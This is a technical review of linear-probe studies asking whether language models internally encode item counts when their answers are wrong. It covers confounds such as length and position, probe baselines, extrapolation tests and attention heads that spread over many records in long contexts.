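A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the right number or had it and failed to report it. When Qwen 2.5 32B answers 12 for eleven words, its estimate may be too rough to distinguish 11 from 12, and a bias toward even numbers may lead it to answer 12. It may also have represented 11 exactly and then replaced it with 12 in its last layers. A sudden collapse at 50 items is ambiguous in the same way, since either the count or the step that turns it into an answer may have failed.

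Correct answers can be just as hard to interpret. In one of Dai and Fan's traces, a model with a capacity of 132 stopped its written tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. It may have represented the number internally or guessed correctly. When a model counts correctly after writing out the items, it has produced new text to count from, so its success doesn't show that the number was available before it started writing.

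## Linear probes on lists and short passages

When a model answers 12 for a list of eleven words, a probe can test whether the model's hidden state separates eleven words from twelve. Five studies from 2026 ran such tests, using repeated words, lists of different words, animals in a short passage, letters within a word, and longer lists of identical symbols. They probed different positions and scored the probes' estimates differently, so a higher score in one study doesn't necessarily mean the model encodes the count better.

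### One word repeated

Venkatesh fitted a separate probe to the answer state at each layer, using one prompt for each list length from 3 to 15. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on. Over these lengths, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.37 items, so most of the probe's estimates round to the right number.

The model's own answers distinguish far fewer of these lists. It answered 8 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, so a probe that only picked up the model's upcoming answer could not have told those lists apart.

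Before the first layer, R² was −0.17. The answer state there is the vector for the last prompt token, which is the same in all thirteen prompts, so the probe can only predict the mean length of its twelve training prompts. Its error on the held-out prompt is 13/12 of the distance between that prompt's length and the overall mean, which gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17. The first layer therefore added nearly all the information about the count to the answer state, which previously held none. This fits the theoretical result that a single attention layer can produce a signal that identifies the count.

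In Llama-3.2-3B, the linear probes' R² exceeded 0.99 in the early and middle layers, then fell to 0.93 in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was about 0.70 to 0.90 in the first eight layers and reached 0.96 to 0.99 in layers 22 to 26. For ten apples, Llama answered 14 and Qwen answered 8.

Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly at length 10 and were mostly right at other lengths, yet linear probes on their last layers reached an R² of only 0.86 and 0.84. An R² of 0.84 leaves a root-mean-square error of 1.5 items, so a probe at that layer would often miss counts that the model gets right. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5 writes numbers digit by digit, so for every length from 10 to 15 the last-layer answer state only has to produce the first digit, 1. A linear probe's score at the last layer is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly.

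Venkatesh also probed eleven lists of 3 to 13 different words. Llama-3.2-1B counted ten different words correctly, but in layers 8 to 11 the probe's average error was larger for different words (0.29 to 0.52 items) than for repeated ones (0.09 to 0.25). Venkatesh concludes that the model encodes the count more cleanly for repeated words, even though it miscounts them. This comparison is weak because it uses only 24 prompts in total. Lists of different words also vary in content, which adds variation to the hidden states unrelated to the count.

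### Lists of different words

Ait Hou and colleagues used more data, with 40 lists of common words for each length from 3 to 15. They also fitted their probes to the answer state. They scored the last-layer probe by rounding its prediction to the nearest whole number and checking whether it matched the list's length. Across the seven models, the probes gave the exact length for 92 to 98% of held-out lists, while the models themselves answered correctly for 30 to 89%.

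Qwen 2.5 32B often answers 12 for lists of eleven words, even though the probe can usually read the right count from its answer state. On these lists, the probe's estimates averaged 11.00 and 85% of them rounded to 11, while the model almost never answered 11. On lists of fifteen, 93% of the estimates were right, but the model never answered correctly. The probe was right on 85% of lists with 10, 12 or 14 words and on 88% of lists with 11, 13 or 15, so it doesn't show the model's 77-point gap between even and odd lengths. Because the answer state usually separates 11 from 12, a lack of precision can't be the main reason the model answers 12, unless it relies on some other, rougher estimate.

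### What the probe recovers when the model is wrong

A natural way to summarise such results is to count the lists on which the probe is right and the model wrong. OLMo 2 32B had 346 of them out of 520, and Qwen 2.5 72B only 51. This seems to suggest that OLMo has far more hidden knowledge of the count, but the total depends heavily on how often the model errs:

P(probe right and model wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(probe right, given model wrong).

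OLMo was wrong on 69.8% of the lists, and the probe was right on 96.2%. If the two were independent, OLMo would be wrong and the probe right on 67.1% of lists. The observed share was 66.5%. In all seven models, the observed share is within about two percentage points of the share expected under independence, so it adds almost no information beyond the two accuracy rates.

The second factor in the formula is more informative. Qwen 2.5 72B answers 89% of lists correctly, so a probe that merely copied its answers would also score 89% overall, despite being wrong on every list the model gets wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore scored the probe on those lists alone.

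| Model | Model right | Probe right | Probe right and model wrong | Probe right, wrong answers only | Probe for the written number, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 96% | 67% | 95% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 92% | 55% | 90% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40% | 94% | 56% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 98% | 52% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 93% | 38% | 89% | 55% |
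| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 25% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 96% | 10% | 86% | 44% |

On the lists that the models got wrong, the probe was still right 85 to 96% of the time, far above the 7% for shuffled counts. Models mostly fail on certain lengths, so a stricter baseline is to always guess the most common length among a model's failures, which would be right 11 to 26% of the time. The probe's accuracy for Qwen 2.5 72B is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 76 to 93%, because it rests on only about 59 wrong answers.

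In every model, the probe was less accurate on the model's wrong answers than on its right ones, by up to 11 percentage points. Some errors may come from a noisier representation of the count, or longer lists may be harder for both the model and the probe. The probe could still decode the true count for most of the wrong answers.

The last column comes from a second probe, which Ait Hou and colleagues fitted to the model's written answer rather than to the true count. It recovered the written number in only 40 to 76% of wrong answers. The true count is therefore easier to decode linearly at the same position than the wrong number the model is about to write.

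This comparison needs care because the answer state of a Qwen 2.5 model doesn't determine the second digit of a two-digit answer, which may explain why the four Qwen-based models have the lowest scores in that column. Llama's output head selects the whole number from the answer state, so the written number must be recoverable there. But the second probe recovered it in only 76% of Llama's wrong answers, so ridge regression with rounding can miss information that the output head uses.

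### Animals in a passage

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, tested whether probes still work when a model has to pick out the items to count. Each prompt contained a short passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Similar animals, such as dogs, served as distractors. The passages contained 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 targets, and Garcia also varied the distractors, passage length and target spacing. This gave 4,320 prompts, 720 for each count.

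The main probe used the average of the hidden states at all positions that mentioned the target. In Qwen3-8B, R² was 0.977 at the first layer, peaked at 0.997 and was 0.992 at the last layer. On easy prompts, which had one to three targets, the best R² was 0.949. R² was lower on these prompts because the counts varied less, not because the probe was less precise. The root-mean-square error was about 0.2 items in both cases.

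Averaging over the targets makes the probe's task easier in two ways. First, the researcher knows which positions to average, whereas the model has to find them. Second, the probe can recover the total even if no single state contains it. If each target's state held only its running index (1, 2, ..., k), the average would be (k + 1)/2, and a linear probe could recover k exactly.

Garcia's tests at the answer state are therefore more relevant to what the model could report. A probe fitted at layer 2 on 800 prompts with one to nine targets had an average error of 0.18 items, and its rounded estimate was right in 96% of held-out cases. In a later comparison on 600 prompts, the rounded estimate was right in 98.7% of cases, while the digit from one to nine that the model rated most likely as the next token was right in 13.7%.

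That 13.7% probably understates what the model can do. When allowed to write freely in one test, it produced text such as "Let's see, I need to count" and almost never reached an answer within the 15-token limit. With the chat format, the first token was the correct digit for only 22% of prompts because the model began with a marker that opens its reasoning, but its final answer was correct for 91%. Much of the gap between probe and model in this study may therefore arise because Garcia scored the model before it would normally answer.

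The gap was much smaller on 540 prompts that were more natural, about dogs, flowers, tools and other everyday items. Garcia found that the model answered 88.7% of these correctly, while the probe's rounded output was correct on 96.3%.

Probes also reached an R² above 0.99 in Pythia-410M, a small research model, and in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. The best layer varied widely, from layer 3 of 24 in Pythia to layer 30 of 32 in Mistral, although Mistral's early layers already carried a substantial signal.

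Two controls suggest that the method doesn't find numbers everywhere. When Garcia shuffled the counts 200 times and refitted the probe, R² averaged −0.04 and never rose above 0.05. On 252 school maths problems with single-digit answers, R² was at most 0.016. These problems normally take several steps to solve, so the model may not represent the answer anywhere before it starts writing, whereas it apparently represents a count by the end of the prompt.

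### Letters within a word

Counting the letters in a word is a different task because the model doesn't receive the letters as separate items. If "apple" is a single token, the model can't count its two p's from the input and must have learned the spelling in training. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information is present in the hidden states of Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning.

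For each letter, the dataset contains 1,000 words for each number of occurrences, from zero up to the highest count with enough words. The probes are linear classifiers rather than ridge regressions, and they score each possible count and pick the highest-scoring one. They were applied to individual tokens, the last token of the word, and the last token of the prompt. Counting a letter within a single token may only require the model to recall the token's spelling, but counting it in a word that spans several tokens also requires combining the counts from each token.

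With so many examples, a probe could memorise each word's letter count. To prevent this, Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, and did the same with tokens in the single-token test. They conclude that the early and middle layers encode the letter counts.

On 10,000 prompts split equally among one, two and three occurrences, the models' accuracy was near the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models usually answered 1 regardless of the word, while Llama models divided their answers almost evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

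### Longer lists

The results so far involve at most 20 items. Dai and Fan probed six open-weight models on lists of identical symbols, up to each model's counting capacity, which gave 28 to 71 reliable lengths per model. They fitted ridge probes to the answer state at about one quarter, one half and three quarters of the network's depth and at the last layer. For each test, they left every list of one length out of the training data, so the probe had to estimate a count it had not been fitted on.

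R² was between 0.94 and 0.999 at every depth of every model, but on such long lists this still allows large errors. The root-mean-square error ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items and grew two- to sixfold from the earliest probed layer to the last. At each model's best layer, the rounded estimate matched the true count in 69 to 96% of cases. This accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points between the first probed layer and the last. Splitting numbers into digits can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell in Llama-3.3-70B, which writes these numbers as single tokens.

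On the same prompts, the models produced the right first token in 31 to 84% of cases. At its best layer, the probe beat this by 19 to 38 percentage points in three models and was within 7 points of it in the other three. So only half of these models clearly had a more exact count in their hidden states than in their answers. The comparison favours models that write numbers digit by digit, since they only need to get the first digit right.

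The probe's errors were nearly the same for neighbouring counts, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, so they were not random noise. This pattern would arise if the states for successive counts lay along a smooth curve instead of a straight line. In that case, a linear probe would understate how well the states separate the counts.

Like the models, the probes did worse on lists that mixed the target with other symbols. Dai and Fan fitted new probes to these mixed lists, and the rounded estimates matched the true count 19 to 29% of the time and were within one item of it 43 to 86% of the time. The probe gave the exact count more often than the model did in three of the six models, and less often in the other three.

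### Past the capacity limit

Dai and Fan also applied the probes from the reliable range to lists up to about 20% longer than each model's capacity. Within the reliable range, the estimate rises by one for each added item. Beyond capacity, the estimate at the earliest probed layer still rose, but by only 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models. In OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, it rose by 0.06 per item at that layer and 0.29 at the next probed layer.

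A typical early-layer estimate rose by about 0.4 for each item added to the list, while the last-layer estimate fell by 0.33 to 1.69. Results for the middle layers varied between models.

Linear probes recovered the exact count past the limit in at most 11% of cases at any layer, less often than the models themselves answered correctly. Dai and Fan conclude that a weakened signal of magnitude remains in the early layers, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer.

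The slopes may also be weaker because the probes were not fitted on lists this long. Ait Hou and colleagues found this problem in Qwen 2.5 32B. A probe fitted on lists of 3 to 10 words gave estimates of about 9.9 for all lists of 11 to 15 words, and none rounded to the right number at any layer. The states did contain the longer counts, since a probe fitted on all lengths recovered most of them. Even a probe fitted on every length except one was right more than 70% of the time when the missing length was between 11 and 14.

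If a probe's estimates flatten or decline on counts outside its training range, that therefore doesn't show that the model's state has stopped tracking the count. In Dai and Fan's test, the probe's training range ends exactly where the model starts to fail, so a change in the estimates at that point could come from either the probe or the model. Fitting the probe only on the shorter half of the reliable range could separate the two explanations. If the estimates also flattened beyond that half, while the model was still counting correctly, the change at the capacity limit would be weak evidence about the model.

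One result suggests that some information about the count survives at the item positions. Dai and Fan fitted a probe to the running index at each item in a single list about 25% longer than the model's capacity. R² was 0.93 to 0.99 at all four depths. However, the probe was trained on neighbouring positions, and in a list of identical items it could equally have used each token's position.

### The studies side by side

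The table gives each study's main result at the most relevant position. The models' accuracy figures are comparable only within a row, because each study scored answers differently.

| Study | Input and range of counts | State probed | Number of prompts | Decoding result | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | One word repeated 3 to 15 times | Answer state, every layer | 13 per model | R² of about 0.99 at the best layer | Three of five models wrong on ten items |
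| Ait Hou and colleagues | 3 to 15 different words | Answer state, last layer | 520 per model | 92–98% exact after rounding | 30–89% |
| Garcia, averaged states | 1 to 12 animals among distractors | Average over target positions | 4,320 | R² of 0.997 in Qwen3-8B | Varies with the answer format |
| Garcia, answer state | 1 to 9 items among distractors | Answer state, early layer | 600 in the comparison | 98.7% exact after rounding | 13.7%, choosing among nine digits |
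| Datta and colleagues | Occurrences of a letter in a word, from 0 | Token, end of word, end of prompt | 1,000 words per letter and count | Letter counts decodable in early and middle layers | Near chance (33%) on counts of 1 to 3 |
| Dai and Fan | Identical symbols, up to the model's capacity | Answer state, four depths | Every length in the reliable range | 69–96% exact at the best layer | 31–84%, first token only |

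In all five studies, a linear probe can recover count information from models that often answer incorrectly. Four find this information early in the network, and Ait Hou and colleagues show that it is still present at the last layer. The probe usually recovers the exact number for lists of up to about fifteen items, but does so less reliably for several dozen identical items. Past the capacity limit, there is evidence for at most a rough representation of the count.

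Exact decoding gets worse towards the end of the network in all six of Dai and Fan's models, but Ait Hou and colleagues still recover more than 90% of list lengths from the last layer. Their shorter lists may account for much of this difference, since an error that grows from 0.1 to 0.4 items rarely changes the rounded count, whereas one that grows from 0.5 to 2 items makes most estimates wrong.

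## Whether a probe reads the count or something that varies with it

A linear probe finds the direction in the hidden states that best predicts its labels. If another quantity rises and falls with the count in every prompt, as length does in lists of identical items, the probe can score just as well by using that quantity instead.

### Length and position

Venkatesh's thirteen prompts with repeated words differ only in the number of apples, so the position of the last token equals that number plus a constant. A probe that recovered only this position would score an R² of 1. The R² of 0.99 in Llama-3.2-1B therefore can't show whether the probe found the count or the position.

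The probe's failure before the first layer doesn't show whether it later reads the count or the position. Llama's rotary embeddings leave each token's own vector unchanged, so at that stage the answer state contains neither. One attention step can supply either. A head that attends equally to all T tokens of a prompt gives the start token a weight of 1/T, which identifies the length just as 1/(k+1) identifies the number of targets, k.

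The probes also worked on lists of different words, so the signal doesn't depend on repetition. But the ten-word list again takes up exactly ten tokens, so length and count still rise together.

Another of Venkatesh's prompts does separate the number of apples from the length of the list. It contains nine apples and one banana and asks for the number of apples, so the right answer is 9 although the list has ten words. All five models got it wrong. Qwen2.5-3B, which counts ten apples correctly, answered 10 for seven of the ten possible positions of the banana. It answered 0 when all the words were "banana", so it doesn't simply report the length. A probe fitted on lists without a banana and applied to this prompt should give about 9 if it follows the number of apples and about 10 if it follows the length, but Venkatesh fitted and tested the probes only on lists without a banana.

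Several other changes to a list would also separate these quantities. The table assumes that each comma is one token.

| Input | Right answer | Length of the list in tokens | Shift in the last token's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten apples | 10 | 10 | none |
| Ten apples after 760 tokens of filler | 10 | 10 | 760 |
| Ten apples separated by commas | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Nine apples and one banana | 9 | 10 | none |
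| Ten random strings | 10 | about 45 | about 35 |

Filler before the list changes only the position of the last token, so a probe could still track the list's length instead of the count. Adding distractors inside the list is a stronger control because it changes the list's length without changing the number of targets.

Ait Hou and colleagues fitted their probes to lists of common words, so the same objection applies. In their printed examples, five common words take up five tokens in Qwen's tokenizer and eleven take up eleven, but eleven rare words take up 31 tokens and eleven random strings take up 49. A probe fitted on common words would therefore greatly overestimate the count on these other lists if it tracked the number of tokens rather than the number of items. Ait Hou and colleagues list a test of this kind of transfer for Qwen 2.5 32B among their methods but report no score for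 it in their probing results.

Qwen 2.5 32B's answers suggest that it represents more than length. The model did better on random strings, and only slightly worse when filler came before the list. These results don't fit an answer based on the number of tokens or the position of the last token. The model must compute something closer to the number of items, although the probe may have found a different signal.

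### Count and length varied independently

In their mixed sequences, Dai and Fan repeated a target symbol among other symbols and varied the number of targets independently of the total length. Across their six models, one linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99, and another recovered the length with an R² of 0.37 to 1.00. A probe that followed only length would score about zero on the count, so the hidden states of all six models contain information about the number of targets that can't be inferred from length.

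Dai and Fan also compared the weight vectors of the two probes. The absolute cosine between the vectors ranged from 0.01 to 0.42, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. They call the directions nearly orthogonal, which fits the lower values better than the higher ones. A cosine of 0.42 is an angle of about 65 degrees, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

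The R² is better evidence than the angle, because a count probe that works at every length must give the same estimate when only the length changes. Whether it does depends on how the hidden state changes as the sequence gets longer, not on the weights of a second probe.

Even when length has been ruled out, a probe may be reading the share of targets (the count k divided by the length L) instead of the count. Attention computes averages, so a head can easily produce this share. Suppose a target appears 1 to 10 times in sequences of 20, 30 or 40 tokens, with every combination equally common. A linear probe given only the share would reach an R² of 0.72 for the count, and one given both the share and the length would reach 0.91.

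A probe could match the lower scores in Dai and Fan's range by combining an item's share with the length, so in some models the probe may have done this instead of finding a count. An R² of 0.99 is harder to explain this way. One could test this by fitting the probe at some lengths and applying it at others, because the count is the product of share and length, which a weighted sum can approximate only over a limited range.

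The probes that Dai and Fan fitted to lists of identical items did not work on the mixed sequences. Those probes may have tracked length, or the distractors may have shifted the hidden states in some other way that disturbed the estimate. In either case, a high score on plain lists doesn't show that the same probe would recover the number of targets in other text.

Garcia's animal passages also control for length. The design combined every count with every setting for distractors, passage length and spacing, with 20 prompts for each of the 216 combinations. Length therefore can't predict the count, as long as passages with the same length setting have the same number of tokens however many targets they contain.

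Garcia also found that the hidden state follows the count more closely in plain lists than in passages. Among prompts with the same count, the last-layer answer state had 84% of its total variance in the passages and 56% in lists with a fixed template, so the count is associated with 16% of the variance in the passages and 44% in the lists. Garcia attributes the difference to the more varied wording of the passages. Length may also contribute, because in a list with a fixed template, anything that changes with length also changes with the count.

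### Whether the probe could fit any labels

A linear probe with thousands of coordinates can fit even random labels when there are few prompts, so the scores come from held-out prompts. With only thirteen prompts, Venkatesh's scores are imprecise, and choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results slightly inflates the best score. But chance can't plausibly explain a held-out R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding.

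Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on probe capacity called a control task. For probes that label words, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity may succeed because of its own capacity rather than because of what the model represents.

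Ait Hou et al. and Garcia used a simpler check. They shuffled the labels among the prompts, and their probes fell to about chance. These probes therefore cannot produce a count from states that have no systematic relation to their labels.

A closer equivalent of the control task would give each count a random label, so that every list of eleven words might be labelled 4. A probe could learn such labels by recognising each count separately, without using their order. In a related test, Dai and Fan trained classifiers to identify the last digit of the count. In the second half of the network, these classifiers were right for 61 to 85% of held-out cases in three models. When they shuffled the digits among whole counts, the same method reached at most 15 to 22%.

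However, none of these shuffles rules out the possibility that a probe relies on length rather than the count. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both length and count, so a probe that relies on either one would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones.

A well-chosen linear probe can also miss information that is present. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* describes a yes-or-no property that a small transformer had learned but that a linear probe identified only 51% of the time. The model represented the property as the product of two others. A linear probe could read each of those two, but it computes a weighted sum, which cannot in general give their product. A linear probe for the count would have the same limitation if a model stored the share of targets and the length but never multiplied them.

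### Information supplied by the researcher

Garcia's main probe averages the hidden states at every mention of the target animal, so the researcher has already located the mentions. If the question comes after the passage, the states at those mentions can't depend on which animal the question asks about, so the researcher's choice of positions determines whether the probe counts cats or dogs.

This help may explain why the R² was already 0.977 at layer 0, the earliest state in Garcia's results. By then the model has had at most one attention step to combine information from different mentions. But one step may be enough to give each mention some signal of its running index, and the total can be recovered from the average of those signals.

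The score of 0.977 is also less impressive than it looks. The six counts (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12) were equally common, so a probe that predicted 2 for every passage with one, two or three targets, and was exactly right on the rest, would get the same score. The actual probe distinguished the small counts to some extent, with an R² of 0.664 on the easy prompts. Its root-mean-square error over all prompts was about 0.58 items, compared with 0.21 at the best layer, so the later layers made the estimate almost three times as precise even though R² hardly changed.

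A probe at the last prompt token works without anyone first locating the targets. On passages with one to nine targets, its R² was 0.960 at layer 0 and 0.993 at layer 2. The model had therefore gathered an accurate count into a single state within its first few layers.

### What the input alone predicts

A probe's score also needs a baseline that doesn't use the model's hidden states. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* shows how such a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Its small transformers were trained to read a sequence of operations, such as rearrangements of four objects, and to predict their combined effect after each step. Four objects have 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time. From step 17 to step 100, the models were right about 8.3% of the time.

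Knowing how often each operation occurred, without knowing the order, is enough to explain why the models were twice as accurate as guessing, so their accuracy doesn't show that they had partly learned to follow the objects. The paper proves that a predictor with only these counts can approach an accuracy of 1/12, or 8.3%, on long random sequences. It can tell from the counts whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the 24 arrangements. In line with this explanation, shuffling the earlier operations hardly changed the models' predictions beyond the short sequences that they tracked exactly.

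Because the input always determines the right count, a baseline for counting should use only features that don't require a model to recognise the targets, such as the number of tokens and the position of the last one. The researcher can fit a regression to these features in the same way as the probe and see how much the hidden states add.

In a list of identical items, a baseline that uses only the list's length already predicts the count perfectly, so no probe can beat it. In Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, length alone explains none of the variation in the count, so the probe's score can show what the model has added. Including the share of targets as another baseline would also show whether the hidden states contain more than an average.

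### Counts and formats outside the training data

A probe's held-out score means different things depending on how the researcher splits the data. Ait Hou and colleagues split their lists at random for their main results, so when they tested the probe on a list of eleven words, its training data included about 32 other lists of eleven words. Those results don't test whether the probe can estimate a count absent from its training data.

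The tests by Dai and Fan and by Venkatesh, and a second test by Ait Hou and colleagues, were stricter because they left all lists of one length at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe trained without lists of nine items can estimate nine correctly only by generalizing from lists of eight, ten and other lengths.

If a probe correctly predicts a count omitted from its training data, this shows that the model's states change in an orderly way from one count to the next. It doesn't show that they represent the count itself, because the probe could interpolate in the same way from any quantity that changes smoothly with the number of items, such as length.

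Extrapolation is a harder test, and the probe that Ait Hou and colleagues fitted to lists of 3 to 10 words failed it. Its estimates for longer lists levelled off near 10. If the probe had found a straight line along which the model adds one step for each item, its estimates would have continued to 11 and beyond. The same is true of a straight-line code for the position of the last token, so the result is evidence against both explanations in their simplest form.

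Along the fitted direction, the longer lists looked like lists of ten words. If every count had its own unrelated direction, the probe's estimates for unfamiliar counts would probably have fallen back towards the training average of 6.5. The longer lists must differ from ten-word lists in other directions, since a probe fitted on all lengths can tell them apart. The count is therefore linearly decodable within the range used to fit the probe, but no single direction from that range extends to all larger counts.

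A probe may also fail to carry over to another format. Garcia fitted probes to 400 natural-language prompts and 400 synthetic ones and found an absolute cosine of only 0.114 between the probes' weight vectors. Garcia concludes that the model encodes counts in different subspaces for the two formats. But with 4,096 coordinates and only 400 prompts, many different weight vectors fit almost equally well, so two probes for the same format might also differ a lot. Applying each probe to the other format would be a more direct test.

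### What a high R² means

The size of the errors behind a given R² depends on the range of counts. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to m, their variance is (m² − 1)/12. The root-mean-square error is then

σ = √((1 − R²)(m² − 1)/12).

If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the estimate rounds to the right integer with probability

P(exact) = 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For counts from 1 to 10 and an R² of 0.91, σ is 0.86 items, so rounding gives the right count only about 44% of the time. The table shows how the expected rounded accuracy changes with the range.

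| R² | Counts from 1 to 10 | Counts from 1 to 20 | Counts from 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 44% | 23% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 61% | 27% |
| 0.999 | Over 99% | 99% | 73% |

A probe would need an R² of about 0.992 to give the exact count 95% of the time for counts up to 10, and about 0.9997 for counts up to 50. An R² of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence for an exact count in a short list, but not in a long one.

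Real errors need not be normal, but the formula comes close to the measured accuracy in two published cases. Garcia used the layer-0 estimate to choose the answer for passages with one to nine targets, and 65.6% of the answers were right. The formula gives 67% for that layer's R² of 0.960. For the last layer of Qwen 2.5 32B, Ait Hou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between the estimates and the true counts from 3 to 15. If the probe is well calibrated, this corresponds to an R² of about 0.994, for which the formula gives 92%, the same as the measured accuracy.

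### What a convincing count probe needs

A probe would give convincing evidence that a model represents a count if the experiment had the following features:

- The number of targets varies independently of the length of the input and the position of its last token.
- The probe does better than a baseline fitted to length, position and the share of targets.
- The probe reads a state that the model can answer from, without the researcher first locating the targets.
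- The probe fails on shuffled labels but succeeds on counts, and preferably formats, that were absent from its training data.
- The researcher reports how often the estimate is exactly right, and over what range of counts, alongside R².

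## Probing for scattered items in long contexts

Shan and colleagues ran the most direct test on scattered items. They probed Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages that contained one to ten audit records and were about 10,000 tokens long regardless of the number of records. They probed each model with its reasoning mode off and on. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences between the modes come from the instructions and the text the model writes, not from separate training.

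### The passages and the probed positions

The researchers fixed ten places for records in each of 30 background texts made from Paul Graham's essays. They produced ten passages from each text by filling only the first place, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. They fit their probes on 200 of the resulting 300 passages and tested them on the other 100.

The researchers described the records before the passage, so the model had the task description while it processed the text, and they asked for the number again at the end. With reasoning off, they also supplied the first word of the answer, "Total:", so that the number had to come next. This avoids a problem in Garcia's study, where Qwen3-8B often began its answer with other text.

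Shan and colleagues probed the last token of each record, where a model could store the running index, and the last token of "Total:", which is the answer state. They reduced every hidden state to sixteen coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. At each position, they then chose the layer where nearest-centroid classification worked best on the fitting passages.

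### The running index without reasoning

With reasoning off, ridge regression recovered the running index at the end of each record with an R² of 0.910 in Qwen and 0.827 in Gemma. Nearest-centroid classification was correct for only 46% of the states in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

These results are more consistent than they appear. Every passage has a first record but only one in ten has a tenth, so low indices are more common and the variance of the index is 6. With that variance, Qwen's R² of 0.910 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.73 records, and Gemma's 0.827 to an error of 1.02. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the predictions would give the exact index about 50% of the time in Qwen and 38% in Gemma. Both methods therefore indicate that the state at a record shows roughly how many records have appeared so far, but often not the exact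 number.

Even this rough signal may reflect a record's position rather than a count. Later records tend to lie further into the passage, and Shan and colleagues note that the index varies with position. If the ten places are spread at random and filled in order, a linear formula using only a record's position would predict its index with an R² of about 0.77. A nearest-centroid classifier given only the position would be right about 36% of the time. Qwen's states clearly beat this baseline, but Gemma's 40% is barely above it.

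*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) reports that probes of language models' internal representations can decode where in a long context the target information lies, even though the models often fail to use it in their answers. The study did not probe for the number of items, but a probe for the running index could pick up the same positional signal.

Removing the task description at the start of the prompt hardly changed the states. On passages with ten records, the average states for the ten indices were arranged almost identically with and without it (similarity above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match). The question at the end can't affect earlier states, so this pattern forms without any instruction to count. The models may keep track of repeated records by default, or the pattern may reflect position, which is nearly the same in both conditions.

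The models also seem unable to use the index to look up a record. In a separate test, Shan and colleagues asked for the city and score of the record at a given place in the order, such as the seventh of ten. Without reasoning, Qwen was right 13% of the time and Gemma 26%, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten records at random. With reasoning, Qwen was right 98% of the time and Gemma 78%.

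### The total without reasoning

The answer state contains a more precise signal. Nearest-centroid classification recovered the total from it in 67% of passages for Qwen and 58% for Gemma, while a classifier using only the position of the last record would again be right about 36% of the time. Position therefore explains less of this result, and the models probably represent something closer to a count.

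Garcia's probe recovered totals of one to nine from Qwen3-8B's answer state in 98.7% of short passages. The difference from Shan and colleagues' result may be due to passage length, method, or both. Garcia used more prompts, and Shan and colleagues used PCA to reduce each state to sixteen coordinates. In Garcia's passages, the count was associated with only 16% of the variance in the last-layer answer state, so PCA may discard directions that carry part of the count. Repeating the same analysis on 1,000-token passages would isolate the effect of length.

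The long-passage results also don't show that a model has the right total when it answers incorrectly. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this on lists of words by scoring their probe only on the model's wrong answers, but Shan and colleagues report no such test. Neither model correctly answered any of the ten test passages with ten records. Since the classifier often fails too, an imprecise total in the answer state could explain many of the wrong answers.

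### Broad retrieval

Shan and colleagues measured how much weight each attention head gives to each record just before the model writes the total, to see how information about the records reaches the answer state. Some heads spread their attention over most of the records at once, a pattern the researchers call broad retrieval.

Let m_j be the attention that a head gives to all the tokens of record j, and let M be the sum of these weights over the N records. Each record's share is p_j = m_j/M. The broad retrieval score is

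B = M · exp(H)/N, where H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j.

H is the entropy of the shares, and exp(H) is the effective number of records that the head attends to. If the head weights k records equally and ignores the others, exp(H) is k. Dividing exp(H) by N gives the effective coverage, which is 100% when the head weights all N records equally.

Suppose a passage has four records and three heads each give them 60% of their attention in total.

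| Weights on the four records | Effective number of records | Effective coverage | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 4.0 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 3.3 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 25% | 0.15 |

A head therefore scores highly only if it gives the records substantial attention and spreads that attention evenly among them. In passages with two to ten records, the 32 highest-scoring heads in Qwen had an average effective coverage of 81%, and the top six in Gemma had 80%, both close to the second row of the table. These heads are a small part of each network (Qwen has 1,152), and the researchers selected them partly for their coverage. Ablating them changed the models' answers more than ablating random heads from the same layers.

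Attention computes averages, but broad retrieval could still produce a total, because the total is twice the average running index, minus one. Garcia's averaging probe could use the same relation. Averaging would also reduce independent errors. With an error of 0.73 per record, a total estimated from ten records would be off by about 2 × 0.73/√10, or 0.46, compared with 0.73 from reading the last record's index alone. This may be why the total is easier to decode than the running index, but nobody has tested it.

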